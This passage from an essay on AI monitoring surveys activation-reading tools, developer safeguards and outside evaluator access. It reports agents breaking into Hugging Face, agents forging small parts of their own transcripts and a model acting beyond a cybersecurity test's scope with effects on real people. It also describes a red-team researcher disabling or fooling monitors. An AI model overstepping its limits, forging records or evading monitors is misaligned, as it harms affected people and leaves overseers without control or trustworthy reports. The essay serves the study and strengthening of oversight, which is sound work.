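NLAs don't depend on single words, but training one on silent reasoning would be harder. The warm start uses summaries of the text before each activation, and that text would be the same at step 1 and step 500. Reconstruction could still teach the verbalizer to distinguish the steps, though researchers would have less text to check its descriptions against. Activation oracles have a similar problem, since they learn from questions whose answers are in the text. Describing all 500 steps at one layer would also take 250,000 tokens.

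A researcher could still use steering to change a vector partway through and see whether the agent's final action changed. This might become the main way to check a reading, because there would be so little text to compare it against.

### What developers use now

Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is sensible, because the text these tools produce is often wrong about details and little is known about its accuracy on motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several other layers of defence for the company's internal agents, including automated review after the fact, restricted environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can block an action.

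OpenAI uses activation probes beneath a model-based reviewer, but it also relies heavily on written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. The problem was coverage, and a better way of reading activations wouldn't have helped if it wasn't running either.

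In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. NLAs and the J-lens, which came later, have produced useful but not yet reliable readings in some of these conditions.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood". A companion article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that one advanced model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

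METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside the company, acting in place of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This reassurance depends on models writing down their plans, so the case for also reading activations grows stronger as models need to write less.

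METR also had doubts about Anthropic's wider evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part of the *Risk Report* on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

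### Access for outside evaluators

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access, receiving extensive non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

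To check a developer's internal monitoring, outside evaluators need access to the model's activations as well as documents. A developer that chooses which transcripts, layers and positions to report can easily, even unintentionally, get readings that support its own view. In the reward-model audit, an NLA at the layer Anthropic normally uses would have missed the root cause. Evaluators with access to activations could choose the layer themselves, run the same text through an earlier version of the model, and measure how often a monitor flags a harmless model.

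At present, the people who discover a problem may not have access to the model's internals. In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, UK AISI observed Claude Mythos 5 taking actions beyond the intended scope, some of which affected real people. UK AISI published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), to which Anthropic's interpretability team contributed.

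The Hugging Face investigation shows the risk of relying on transcripts when nobody can examine the model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts. METR had no way to query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful forgeries, though it couldn't rule out better ones.

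Developers can prepare for such investigations with fairly little storage. They need to keep only the model and a record of the exact tokens, because the weights and the text determine the activations. An investigator could then recompute any activation later, apart from small numerical differences. For a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per activation, storing every activation at two bytes per number would instead take 96 gigabytes for a 100,000-token session. The agent must not be able to alter the token record, because recomputing from a forged transcript would produce activations for text the model never processed.

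Giving outsiders a model's weights creates a security risk, so evaluators may have to work inside the company. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose this in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Their evaluators would test a developer's claims, including that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents, would detect a model operating without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. The last claim is hard to check from outside because developers often build monitors from their own models.
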